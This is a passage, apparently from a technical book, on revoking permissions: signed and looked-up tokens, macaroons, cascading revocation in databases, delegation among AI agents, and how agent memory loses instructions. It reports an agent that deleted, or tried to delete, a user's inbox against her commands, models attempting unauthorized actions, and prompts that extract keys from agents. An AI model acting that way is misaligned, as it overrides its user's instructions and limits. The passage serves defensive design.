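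These protections work only where the processor maintains the tags. If the mail program sends a CHERI capability to another computer, the capability arrives as ordinary data and gives no access there. A permission meant for use across a network needs some other protection against forgery, and a sweep of the woman's laptop cannot find copies on other computers.

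## Revoking tokens across a network

The woman's mail program runs on her laptop, but her mailbox is on a provider's server in another city, and no kernel or processor controls both machines. So the program has to send its permission as a string of bits, called a token. It can copy those bits into a file, a log or a message to another program, where no sweep will find them. To revoke the permission, the woman has to get the mail server to reject a token it used to accept.

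*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares ways of delegating permissions. It reports that almost all systems in production use OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a user give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and a resource server, here the mail server, accepts them. These are often separate machines, so a revocation recorded on the authorization server may have no effect until the resource server receives the update.

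### Signed tokens and looked-up tokens

A signed token contains the permission itself, for example "mail program, read and send, valid until 12:15". The authorization server adds a digital signature, which it computes from this text with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can change "12:15" to "18:00" and produce a signature that passes the check.

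A looked-up token can be a random string. The authorization server stores the permission in a table under that string, and the mail server queries the authorization server to check whether the token is still valid and what it allows. In OAuth, this query is called introspection. The string is like a kernel handle, but a handle works only for the program whose table it belongs to, while anyone who learns the string may be able to use it.

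Suppose the woman revokes the permission at 12:05. If the token is signed, its text, its signature and the public key don't change, and it doesn't expire until 12:15. A check that uses only these and the clock must still accept it. The authorization server could replace its key, but that would also invalidate every other token signed with the old key. If the token is looked up, the authorization server changes one entry in its table, and the next introspection returns a different answer. So the woman can withdraw only the looked-up token immediately, and only if the mail server checks it with the authorization server at every use.

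Signed tokens are popular because the mail server can check one in a fraction of a second without contacting anybody. Some kinds also let a holder delegate while offline, by signing a narrower permission for someone else. Bucci and colleagues point out that the holder of a random string must contact a server to get a narrower or separately revocable version.

### Ways to withdraw a token

Amoeba, a distributed operating system from the 1980s, had each server keep a secret random number for every object in a private table. If the woman's outbox is object 12, her own capability contains the object's number, a list of rights and the random number. To make a version with fewer rights, the server combines the random number with the shorter list and puts the result through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a program presents the capability, the server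 repeats the calculation and compares its result with the one in the capability. If the program has added a right to the list, the two won't match.

To revoke access, the server replaces the random number. Every existing capability for the outbox then stops working, wherever it has been copied. This also cuts off the birthday program, as advancing a version count in EROS does.

A revocation list lets the issuer revoke individual tokens. Each signed token carries an identifier, and the mail server refuses any token whose identifier is on the list. A compact version has one bit for each token. Each token contains its position in the list, and the issuer revokes it by changing the bit at that position from 0 to 1. A list covering a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The mail server can fetch the list once a minute and use that copy to check every request from every program.

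Losing data from a revocation list is riskier than losing it from a table of valid tokens. If an entry disappears from the list, a revoked program works again and the woman may not notice, whereas an entry missing from the table makes the mail server refuse a program that should have access, and somebody will probably complain. The mail server should therefore refuse access if the list is missing or damaged, for the same reason that a disable flag saved on disk should default to "false".

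RFC 7009, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines OAuth's standard method for revoking tokens. A program sends the authorization server a token to invalidate. It can do this when its user logs out, but a hijacked program can't be relied on to do so. The woman therefore needs a way to make the request herself, such as through her provider's account page.

A successful reply means only that the authorization server has recorded the revocation. Zagidulin and Caballero explain that a resource server, such as the mail server, either detects the revocation through introspection or waits for the token to expire. If the mail server checks only signatures, it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

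Short lifetimes limit that wait. The authorization server can give the mail program a signed access token that lasts 15 minutes and a refresh token that lasts much longer. The program uses the access token with the mail server and exchanges the refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires. The authorization server looks up the refresh token at each exchange, so once the woman revokes it, the program can't get another access token, though it can keep using the one it has until it expires.

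This arrangement is a kind of lease. It is useful when the network fails because the permission ends without anyone having to deliver a message. The disadvantage is that a program that should keep its access also loses it if it can't reach the server that renews leases.

Macaroons are tokens to which each holder can add conditions. Researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced them in 2014. The issuer uses a secret key, K, and a keyed hash function, H, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short tag. Suppose the mail program wants to pass on a narrower version of its token:

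```
tag0 = H(K, "token 17")
tag1 = H(tag0, "read only")
tag2 = H(tag1, "until 17:00 on Tuesday")
```

The mail program starts with `tag0`. It adds the two conditions and gives the calendar program the text and only the last tag, `tag2`. The calendar program can add a third condition by using `tag2` as the next key. It can't remove "until 17:00 on Tuesday", because it would need `tag1` and can't reverse the hash to get it. The mail server has K, so it can recompute all the tags and check that the last one matches the one it received.

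Bucci and colleagues recommend keyed hashes where signatures would take too much computation. Macaroons use keyed hashes, so any server that can check a macaroon also has the key to make one. Checking a signature takes only a public key, which can't be used to forge signatures, so macaroons require trusting more machines than signatures do.

If the mail server stores a separate key K for each original token, deleting K revokes that token and every narrower version of it. A holder can also add a condition that requires recent proof from another service. For example, the mail program could require the calendar program to get a new proof every minute from a service that the mail program controls. The mail program could then cut off the calendar program by having that service stop issuing proofs. The mail program's own token would still work because the condition applies only to the version it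 passed on.

### How long a program can keep going after revocation

Suppose the woman presses "revoke" at noon, and her request takes one second to reach the authorization server. Just before it arrives, the mail program renews its access token for another 15 minutes. The mail server's clock is five seconds slow, so the server accepts the token for five seconds after it expires. The program can therefore keep sending until about 12:15:06.

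```
worst-case delay = propagation
                 + remaining lifetime (or cache time)
                 + clock error
```

Propagation time is how long a revocation takes to reach the place where the system records it. For a token that the mail server checks by lookup, the cache time is how long the server reuses a response before querying again. If the server measures a 60-second cache time on its own clock, starting when it sends the query, a difference between its clock and that of the system it queries doesn't matter.

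*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives a similar rule for a checker that works from a lease while disconnected from the main system. The checker can keep accepting revoked permissions for at most the time left on the lease, plus the uncertainty between the clocks, plus the time it takes to act on the change.

The table assumes that the mail program makes two calls a second and uses the figures for propagation and clock error from the example.

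| | 15-minute signed token | Looked-up token, 60-second cache | Looked-up token, no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining lifetime or cache time | 900 seconds | 60 seconds | 0 |
| Clock error | 5 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Propagation | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| Worst-case delay | 906 seconds | 61 seconds | 1 second |
| Calls accepted in that time | 1,812 | 122 | 2 |
| Requests to the authorization server | 4 an hour | 60 an hour | 7,200 an hour |

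If each call sends a message, up to 1,812 messages could go out under the signed token after the woman has tried to stop them. If she revokes the token at a random point in its life, it has about seven and a half minutes left on average, enough for 900 calls. With the cache, the average is about 60 calls.

Shortening the signed token's lifetime to one minute would reduce its worst-case delay to 66 seconds, or 132 calls. The program would then renew it 60 times an hour, so both the delay and the number of requests would be close to those of the 60-second cache. But the authorization server can't shorten the lifetime indefinitely, because a mail server whose clock is five seconds fast would refuse a five-second token as soon as the program received it.

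The authorization server could also notify the mail server directly when it revokes a signed token. The mail server would then have to remember the token's identifier until the token expires. This shortens the delay to a second or two, but the woman can't count on that, because the delay could again be as long as 906 seconds if the notification doesn't arrive.

Even without a cache, a token can become invalid just after the mail server checks it. Schrock's draft concludes that a status check can't guarantee an immediate stop unless the check and the decision to act happen in the same transaction. The formula also covers only new calls, and a job that the program has already started may continue after its token becomes invalid.

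### When the revocation service is unreachable

If the mail server loses its connection to the authorization server, it can't check whether the woman has revoked a looked-up token. It then has to either refuse all such tokens or accept some that may be invalid.

According to Zagidulin and Caballero, KYA-OS, a specification for identifying AI agents and their permissions, treats a permission as revoked if the checker can't reach the status list or if the list is malformed or unsigned. The result of the check also records whether the checker read a live list, and the highest level of conformance requires a live list.

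Refusing every request while the revocation service is down protects the woman from a program she has just cut off, but it also stops every program that depends on the service, including the one that produces her daily summary. Anyone able to overload the service could cause such an outage deliberately.

If the mail server accepts tokens when it can't reach the revocation service, the summary keeps running, but an intruder who has stolen a token can keep using it after it is revoked by blocking that connection. If the server accepts old answers from the service with no time limit, there is no upper bound on how long a revocation can take to reach it.

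The server for the woman's mailbox should treat reading and sending differently when it can't check whether a permission has been revoked. It should refuse to send, because the wrong message can do harm that she can't undo. It could let programs keep reading for ten minutes after the last successful check, in which case a revoked program could read for at most 601 seconds, or 1,202 calls. A hijacked program could copy a lot of mail in that time, so a mailbox full of medical records would justify a shorter grace period or none.

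Signed tokens lead by default to a compromise between stopping programs immediately and letting them run throughout an outage. The mail server can still check the tokens' signatures, so programs keep working at first. However, they cannot renew their tokens, so they all stop working within about 15 minutes.

The mail server can also keep the revocation record itself. This is how zCaps work, which are signed capabilities that holders can pass on and restrict. Any holder in the chain can send a revocation to the resource server, which checks its own records each time a capability is used. The server doesn't need to contact another service, but the woman's request still has to reach it. Until the server confirms the change, her phone should show the revocation as pending.

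UCAN, a related system, lets each installation decide how revocations spread, such as from machine to machine, but doesn't define what happens when the network splits. Zagidulin and Caballero consider network splits an open problem for every design in their survey, because each one stores the revocation somewhere that the checker or the revoker must be able to reach. Refusing everything, as KYA-OS does, avoids accepting revoked permissions but also rejects valid ones.

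### Why an AI agent needs its own token

The simplest way to give an AI agent access to a mailbox is to paste the user's own token into its instructions. As with a shared password, the user then can't revoke the agent's access alone, because the authorization server's table has no separate entry for the agent. Revoking the token would also cut off her phone, which uses the same token.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, for storing users' logins as cookies. They say this limited users' ability to revoke the agent's access, control its permissions and review what it had done.

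They propose using three tokens instead. The first is an ordinary ID token, which an identity provider already issues when a person logs in to many websites. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third is a new delegation token, which connects the other two. The woman would use them like this:

1. She logs in to her identity provider.
2. She registers the agent there, or the company that supplies the agent does so for her.
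3. She signs a delegation token that refers to her ID token and the agent's, and lists what the agent may do.
4. The agent presents its tokens to the mail server, which verifies them before granting access.

She can now revoke the delegation token and stay logged in on her phone. The mail server can also record in its log whether she or the agent sent each message.

South and colleagues say that the delegation token should state conditions for its validity, "such as expiration time or revocation endpoints". If the token has only an expiry time, the woman can't end the permission early. A revocation endpoint, which is an address where a service can check or change the token's status, lets her do that, but the delay depends on how often the mail server checks it. The paper proposes a framework and doesn't measure how quickly a revocation would take effect.

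The paper discusses several objections. Building on existing login systems could give large identity providers more power and more information about what people do. The extra steps could discourage small developers, and repeated sign-ins would be a nuisance. The paper argues that an imperfect system would still improve security now. It also considers verifiable credentials, signed statements that don't depend on one central provider, but describes them as needing further work to match the existing support for revocation. For revocation alone, the woman could get most of the benefit from an ordinary OAuth token issued separately to the agent. The other two tokens mainly help the mail server identify who is acting and for whom.

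A separate token helps only if the agent can't also use the woman's. If the agent works in a browser where she is logged in, it may still be able to send mail through her session after she has revoked its token. It should therefore run in a browser profile without her cookies.

The agent may also leak its token. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and Zagidulin and Caballero warn that they tend to turn up in logs and in the text an agent is processing. If an agent runs for ten seconds and leaves a 15-minute token in a log, the token remains usable after the agent has finished. One defence is to tie the token to a secret key and require a fresh signature from that key with every request, so that a copied token is useless by itself. OAuth has a standard for this, called DPoP, but current security guidance recommends such protection without requiring it,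 and most services don't use it.

Zagidulin and Caballero also want to keep the key outside the agent, because a cleverly written prompt might get the agent to reveal it. A conventional program would hold the key and sign requests for the agent. The woman could then stop the agent in a second way, by having that program refuse to sign any more requests, much like switching off a caretaker. This takes effect without any notice to the mail server, provided that each signature covers a single request and no other copy of the key exists.

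### What the standards and drafts specify

RFC 7009 is an IETF standard, but several newer proposals for agents are not. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and an individual draft is one that no IETF working group has taken on. Drafts expire within six months unless their authors replace them. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* is also a draft. The foundation's working group has agreed on it, but the foundation's steering committee has not yet approved it. It compares the texts of specifications, so it is better evidence of what they require than of how fast real services revoke tokens.

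| Specification | Status | Where the revocation takes place | If the news doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 7009 | IETF standard | Authorization server | Signed tokens work until they expire |
| AAuth | Individual Internet-Draft | Servers that issue the permissions | Tokens work until they expire |
| Delegated SD-JWT | Individual Internet-Draft | Issuer of the original credential | Expiry is the suggested fallback |
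| Schrock's bounded capabilities | Individual Internet-Draft | Shared store that every checker must use | A checker working from a lease accepts until it lapses |
| zCaps | Draft from outside the IETF | Resource server | The server keeps accepting until expiry |
| KYA-OS | Specification from a Decentralized Identity Foundation working group | Issuer's status list | An unreachable list counts as revoked |

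AAuth comes from a co-author of OAuth who considers OAuth a poor fit for agents. Each user has a Person Server, which represents the user and approves the agent's requests. An agent's work belongs to a "mission", and once the Person Server revokes a mission, it refuses further requests for tokens under that mission. Tokens the agent already has can continue to work, because the resource checks them without contacting their issuer. The AAuth draft sets no fixed lifetime for these tokens, but its examples include one hour, in which an agent making two calls a second could make 7,200 calls.

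AAuth also tells resources to keep using their saved copies of public keys for up to 24 hours if they can't fetch new ones. This lets agents keep working through an outage, but a resource could go on accepting a stolen signing key for a day after its owner withdrew it.

The delegated SD-JWT draft extends a format for signed credentials so that a person can use her credential to authorize an agent without contacting the organisation that issued it. She can't revoke the agent's permission separately, because only the original credential has a status list, and revoking that credential cancels everything that depends on it. A company can run a server that publishes a revocation list at all hours, but the draft acknowledges that an individual has no easy way to send revocations to everyone who might check the credential. It suggests short expiry times instead.

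Schrock's proposal is experimental and has a prototype in JavaScript. Its signed permission has a budget, such as $2,500 for supplies, and a shared store records how much the agent has spent. The permission also specifies whether revoking it affects permissions the agent has passed on. In an emergency, the store can freeze a whole group of permissions and advance an epoch counter. Just before an action goes to an outside provider, the store checks that the group isn't frozen and that the epoch hasn't changed since it reserved the money. A permission that lets an automatic detector order a freeze can't also let it lift one.

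A budget also limits the damage during the delay before a revocation takes effect. If the woman allows the mail program 20 messages a day, a hijacked program can't send 1,812 in the last 15 minutes before its token expires. But a signed token can't record how often the program has used it. Schrock requires every server that accepts the permission to keep the count in the same store, which means contacting the store for each action. Without it, three mail servers that each enforced the limit separately could let the program send 60 messages a day.

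## What should be lost when permissions have been passed on

Suppose Alice lets Bob and Carol edit a sign-up list and share that access with others. Bob and Carol each give Dave access. If Alice then revokes Bob's access, should Dave keep his?

Two simple rules for revoking Bob's access both give bad results. If the revocation removes everything below Bob, Dave loses access even though Carol, whom Alice still trusts, wants him to have it. If it removes only Bob's own access, everyone who got access from Bob alone keeps it, including any accomplice he let in. Redell concluded that in this case Dave should ideally lose the capability he got from Bob and keep the one he got from Carol. Alice can't achieve this with a list of people to cut off, because the list can only remove both of Dave's capabilities or neither. She would also have to know who gave him each capability.

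Redell's link segments give the right result without such a list, because Dave has two capabilities and only one of them leads through Bob's link. A derivation tree can do the same if it places each copy below the capability it was copied from. But many systems record only that Dave may edit the list, so they need a rule for deciding whether he still has that permission.

### The rule that databases adopted

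In cascading revocation, withdrawing a permission from Bob also withdraws it from the people he gave it to, the people they gave it to, and so on. The crudest version, a tree cascade, withdraws the permission from everyone below Bob. Databases use a version that lets people keep the permission if they also received it from another source.

That version comes from Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, who designed it for System R, a database system under development at IBM. They required that a revocation leave the permissions as they would have been if the revoked grant had never happened. System R therefore records who made each grant and when. When someone withdraws a grant from Bob, it works like this:

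1. It deletes that grant.
2. Among Bob's remaining grants that let him pass the permission on, it finds the earliest.
3. It deletes every grant that Bob made before that time. If he has no such grant left, it deletes everything he passed on.
4. It repeats these steps for each person who has just lost a grant.

The example below adapts one from *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997). Alice created the sign-up list, and anyone who receives access may pass it on. At time 90, Alice revokes Bob's access.

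| Time | Grant | After Alice revokes Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Alice to Bob | deleted |
| 30 | Alice to Carol | remains |
| 40 | Bob to Dave | deleted, because Bob has no other source |
| 50 | Dave to Erin | deleted, because Dave's remaining grant dates from time 60 |
| 60 | Carol to Dave | remains |
| 70 | Dave to Frank | remains |
| 80 | Erin to Grace | deleted, because Erin has no other source |

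Dave keeps his access through Carol, but Erin loses hers, because Dave would have had nothing to pass on at time 50 if Alice had never given Bob access. This may seem harsh, since Dave could legitimately give Erin access now, but he can restore it with a new grant.

The times also prevent two people from preserving each other's access after a revocation. Suppose Dave had granted access back to Bob at time 45. After Alice's revocation, Bob and Dave would still have grants from each other. But Bob's grant to Dave was made at time 40, before Dave's grant to Bob, so the system would delete it. Dave's earliest remaining grant would then be Carol's at time 60, which came after his grant to Bob, so the system would delete that grant too.

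Ronald Fagin published a correction to this scheme in 1978. Griffiths and Wade had said that if the same person makes the same grant twice, the system should keep only the earlier time. Suppose Dave had granted Erin access again at time 75, after Carol had given him access. The original scheme ignores this second grant, so when it deletes the one from time 50, Erin loses access she should have kept. Fagin's version records both grants, so the one from time 75 survives. If Dave later wants to revoke Erin's access, one command withdraws all his duplicate grants to her, according to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of Purdue University course slides.

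Alice may want a stricter result. She might have given Bob access for a project that Dave and Frank were also working on, and want all access for that project to end together. Under the basic rule, Frank keeps his access because of Carol's grant to Dave, which Alice may know nothing about. Griffiths and Wade therefore let people label their grants. If Alice, Bob and Dave all attach the project's label, revoking Alice's grant to Bob also revokes Dave's grant to Frank, whatever other access Dave has.

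System R checks a user's permission for a table only once per transaction, and a transaction may contain several commands. If Alice revokes Bob's access after that check, he can keep using the table until his transaction ends.

### When a cascade removes too much

The usual reason for revoking a permission may be innocent. If Bob gets promoted and no longer manages the sign-up list, the people he chose to help with it may still need their access. A cascade removes that access, and someone then has to grant it all again. Bertino and colleagues add that a cascade disables application programs that depend on the deleted permissions.

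They propose non-cascading revocation as an alternative. The system deletes Bob's access but reassigns to Alice the grants he made with it. In the example, Bob's grant to Dave at time 40 becomes a grant from Alice to Dave, still dated 40. Dave therefore had access when he made his grant to Erin, so Erin and Grace keep theirs and only Bob loses access.

This makes Alice the recorded grantor of access she never chose to give Dave. Bertino and colleagues suggest showing her the reassigned grants or keeping a log of who originally made them. The log would help identify who gave Dave access if he later misused it.

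Bob's access can also return after Alice deletes it. Dave still has access through Carol, so he can give it to Bob again, perhaps without knowing that Alice objected. To prevent this, Bertino and colleagues allow negative authorizations, which are explicit denials that override any grant to the same person. A denial blocks the grants Bob has received without deleting them, so Alice can suspend his access for a week, then restore it by removing the denial. Anyone who already got access from Bob keeps it during the suspension, unless Alice denies them too.

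In 2001, Åsa Hagström and colleagues classified revocation rules along three dimensions:

- *Propagation* is the effect on people further down the chain. When Alice revokes Bob's access, Dave may or may not lose the grant he received from Bob.
- *Dominance* is the effect on grants from other people. Suppose Alice has also given Dave access directly and now withdraws it. A strong revocation removes Carol's grant to Dave too, since Carol's own access depends on Alice. A weak one leaves it in place.
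- *Resilience* is the effect on later grants. If Alice only deletes Bob's access, Dave can grant it again on Wednesday. If she issues a denial, Dave's new grant has no effect.

Denials can make the rules much harder to apply, because the system must settle conflicts between grants and denials from different people. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (Cramer, Van Hertum and Lapauw, 2016) proves that one form of resilient revocation is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

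### Two histories with identical permissions

All these rules depend on how people got their permissions. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *ResidualAuth* that a complete list of current permissions isn't enough to apply the rules. In their example, an organization lets two software agents export data, then revokes its grant to Agent 1.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Organization to Agent 1; Agent 1 to Agent 2 | The same two grants, plus organization to Agent 2 |
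| Who may export before the revocation | Both agents | Both agents |
| Who may export after the revocation | Neither agent | Agent 2 |

Before the revocation, an access-control list would be identical in both histories, and so would a fuller table showing, for every pair, whether a chain of grants leads from one to the other. But Agent 2's next request should be refused in one history and allowed in the other.

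Choi and colleagues use this to define what a checker has to remember. A history's residual authorization state is the set of future sequences of grants, revocations and uses that would be valid after it. The checker doesn't have to keep the original records, but it must keep enough information to tell two histories apart if their states differ, meaning that some sequence would be valid after one but not the other.

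The number of states grows quickly. Suppose Alice grants access to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave. Alice might also have granted access directly to Carol and Dave, and Bob might have granted it directly to Dave. Each of these three extra grants may or may not exist, so there are eight possible histories, and everybody has the same access and the same people downstream in all of them. Later revocations can expose each difference. For example, if Bob and Carol withdraw any grants they made to Dave, he keeps his access only if Alice gave it to him directly.

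With 100 agents below the owner, there are 4,950 possible extra grants of this kind. If any of them may exist and the checker keeps only half of the information about them, its answers about a randomly chosen grant will be wrong at least 11% of the time on average. Further computation can't reduce this error because it can't recover the lost information.

Choi and colleagues also calculate how much memory the checker needs. If nobody can revoke anything, it needs only one bit per agent for each permission, or 100 bits for 100 agents. With revocation, it may need a bit for every possible grant. Each of the 100 agents could receive access from the owner or any of the other 99, which makes about 10,000 bits. A cascade deletes some grants, but the memory required still grows with the square of the number of agents.

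Allowing each agent only one grantor at a time reduces the storage needed. Seven bits are enough to record which of 100 possible grantors an agent has, if any, so the full record fits in 700 bits. But this rules out the case that caused the difficulty, in which Dave has access from both Bob and Carol.

Even 10,000 bits is only 1.25 kilobytes. Names, times and signatures take up more room, but storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a system of this size. Keeping the record complete and applying every change correctly is harder.

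### How well language models keep the record

Choi and colleagues also tested language models on this task. They built pairs of episodes with the same current permissions, revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it answered both episodes correctly, so always answering "allow" would earn a score of zero.

In one test, four models received an extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes). They answered 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs correctly. When a trusted source also told them whether the current request was allowed, they answered 16, 16, 16 and 15 correctly. This shows that the models could follow a decision when they didn't have to work it out themselves.

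The extract may have left out information the models needed, so their low scores don't show that they reason badly. GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly from the full history and none from the extract. The two extracts in every pair were identical, so no model could have told from them which answer was right.

Choi and colleagues tested record-keeping directly by having two models, Qwen and Gemma, write their own memory of the permissions. Each model received the events in eight batches of eight. After each batch, it kept only a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which was always enough for an exact list of grants. It then learned of one more revocation and answered a question. For comparison, the models answered the same questions with the exact list or the full history.

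| What the model could consult | Pairs Qwen got right | Pairs Gemma got right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact list of grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Memory it had written | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

A wrong answer could result from an error in the saved memory or from the model misusing a correct one. To distinguish these causes, Choi and colleagues had an ordinary program load each saved memory, apply four possible later revocations and work out the answers by fixed rules.

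Qwen often failed to keep an adequate record. Its memories were in a readable form but failed the program's tests in 17 of the 32 pairs involving direct revocations and 19 of the 32 involving expired permissions. Gemma's memories of expired permissions passed in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. In the other 15, it had kept what the tests required but failed to use it.

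Gemma had a different problem with cascades, where its memories sometimes kept a grant but omitted the earlier grant it depended on. The program rejected at least one memory in each of the 32 pairs. When it instead discarded the faulty entries and used the rest, it answered the questions correctly in 31 pairs, though a strict checker couldn't have relied on the record.

These results come from two models and artificial episodes, and passing four tests doesn't prove that a memory would handle every later event. The models were also told that the exact list was complete but that their memories might have gaps, which could account for some of the difference in scores. Even so, the results are a good reason not to make a model's memory the only record of who granted what.

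A separate test compared two ways of acting on Qwen's decisions. Each way, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 episodes. All eight took effect when its own decision was final, but none did when an outside check compared each request with a trusted record. Qwen's judgement was equally poor in both cases, with no complete pair correct.

### Keeping independent grants across organizations

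When nobody has a full record, a tree cascade is the safer choice. If Alice removes every permission she can trace below Bob, Dave may lose legitimate access, but none of the people she has traced can keep access that depended only on Bob. To let Dave keep his access, she needs evidence that Carol granted it and had the right to do so. That evidence is harder to collect when the agents belong to different organizations.

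Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a way to do this for AI agents. VERA revokes a single grant, then checks which agents still have an unbroken chain of grants from a trusted starting point:

```
agents that lose access = agents with a chain before the revocation
                          but none after it
```

Under VERA's rule, only Bob loses access in the sign-up example. Dave still has a chain through Carol, and Erin has one through Dave. The database rule gives a different result for Erin because it depends on whether Dave had an independent right to give her access at time 50, and VERA's doesn't. The database rule is better if Alice wants to undo everything that followed from a grant she should never have made, while VERA's is better if she has only changed her mind about Bob and wants to disturb as few other people as possible.

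To compare VERA with simpler rules, Liu and colleagues recorded 500 runs of test workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, and then simulated withdrawing 1,960 grants, one at a time. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, and 13 of these had an agent with more than one grantor. A tree cascade removed the right set of agents in 35.7% of cases. A cascade that stopped at one organization's boundary removed the right set in 49%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss should have spread to another organization.

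VERA was right every time, but Liu and colleagues used its own rule to define the right answer. The comparison is more useful as evidence of how often the simpler rules give wrong answers, though that depends on the workflows they chose. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs contained an agent with several predecessors. This suggests that shared agents are common, though a connection in a workflow isn't always a grant of permission.

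When several grants are revoked together, the system can't simply evaluate each revocation separately and combine the results. Suppose Alice revokes her grants to Bob and Carol, who were Dave's only sources of access. When the system considers either revocation alone, Dave still appears to have the other source, so the system removes Bob's and Carol's access but leaves Dave's. It must remove both grants before looking for remaining chains, or process one revocation fully before starting the next. In 39,991 simulated batches on randomly generated graphs, combining separate results left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of cases.

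VERA also lets an organization check the result without asking a central service. This takes four kinds of signed record:

- The organization responsible for the grantor signs each grant.
- The organization responsible for the recipient signs a complete list of the grants that recipient has accepted. Without this list, someone could hide Carol's grant and make it look as though Dave had lost all his sources.
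- The participating organizations sign a list of all agents that have access, so nobody can leave an agent out of the calculation.
- A signed log records revocations, and an organization can detect if someone later supplies an older or altered version.

For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the ones that should lose access took about 2 milliseconds and checking the proof took 464 milliseconds, mostly because of the signatures. An organization does this when it receives a revocation, not every time an agent acts. The proof was about two-thirds the size of the full signed record, so it reveals a good deal about which agents work together.

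VERA treats any one valid grant as enough. If a payment needs approval from both Bob and Carol, Dave should lose permission to make it as soon as either withdraws, but VERA's calculation would let him keep it. Liu and colleagues also assume that organizations don't sign contradictory records, and they leave the delivery of revocations to another system.

Even when Dave should keep his access, he may still be running a job he started under Bob's permission. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that leaving such a shared worker alone could let it continue on authority that no longer exists. They require the system to switch the work explicitly to an independent source of authority, such as Carol's grant.

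Alice's choice of rule should depend on why she is revoking Bob's permissions. If he has changed jobs, his grants are probably still reasonable, and she can avoid needless disruption by reassigning them to herself. If an intruder has taken over his account, she has little reason to trust any grants made from it. She could first deny access to everyone below Bob, then restore it for people like Dave once she confirms that they also have permission from an independent source. This interrupts some legitimate work until she finishes checking, but a message sent by the intruder's accomplice can't be taken back.

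## Permissions an AI agent remembers and permissions a monitor holds

Suppose the woman's mail program is an AI agent, and on Tuesday she types "stop sending mail, but keep writing the daily summary" into its chat window. Whether the agent still follows that instruction on Thursday depends on what its memory contains by then and how the model interprets those contents.

At each step, a language model works from its context, the text given to it by the surrounding software, or runtime. *Memorix* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the runtime runs a tool the model asks for, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The runtime adds some of an agent's memory to the context automatically, such as files of standing rules, which it includes in full. The rest stays in a separate store, which the runtime searches for records that resemble the current question. According to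 *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), most practical agents combine a context with a store in this way. If the search misses the right record, the agent acts as if the record had never been stored.

Whether the woman's instruction is in the context, the store or both, it is only information for the model. The runtime still has the credential for the mail server and will send any message the model submits. A disable flag inside the program has a similar weakness, but the program at least tests the flag by a fixed rule, whereas the effect of the woman's instruction depends on everything else in the model's context.

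Writing the instruction in a rules file doesn't change this. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file with four coding agents and concluded that the file worked as advice, which each agent interpreted differently. The agents rarely tried to do what the file forbade, so fifteen runs per boundary were too few to support a statistical conclusion. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

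### How an instruction drops out of memory

A model can take in only so much text at once, so when an agent's context fills up, the runtime replaces the older text with a summary. This process, called compaction, may leave out the most important instruction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her messages to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, this had worked well on a small test inbox. She says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete e-mails despite repeated commands to stop.

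Measurements suggest that such losses are common. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often reread a description from a file, but a prohibition that someone typed during the session may exist nowhere else. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and attaching them to the summary preserved most of them. This would help the woman, though the instruction would still only be advice to the agent.

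Removing text from the context doesn't always remove its influence, because servers that run language models can save intermediate calculations for text they have already processed. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia describe, the runtime abandoned a line of work and deleted its text, but the saved calculations still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the calculations fixed every case.

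### Revoked facts that a memory system still returns

A separate store avoids compaction, but the agent then depends on what a search of that store returns. When a newer fact contradicts an older one, many memory systems keep the old fact but mark it invalid, which preserves the history for later audits. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether that mark stops an agent from acting on the old fact, using five systems that provide separate stores: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

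The researchers wrote nine scenarios, most of which paired an old policy with a new one that reversed it. In one, the old policy let staff send personal information to outside vendors and the new policy forbade it. The researchers put both policies in the store, asked an ordinary question and gave the search results to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The model received the text of each record but not its date or its mark, which is how applications normally use these systems. The researchers ran nine models from six companies ten times on every scenario, for 810 trials per setup.

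The researchers sometimes wrote the policies directly in the store's own format, marking the old one as replaced where the system allowed it. Other times they supplied the policies as ordinary text, and the system had to detect that one had replaced the other.

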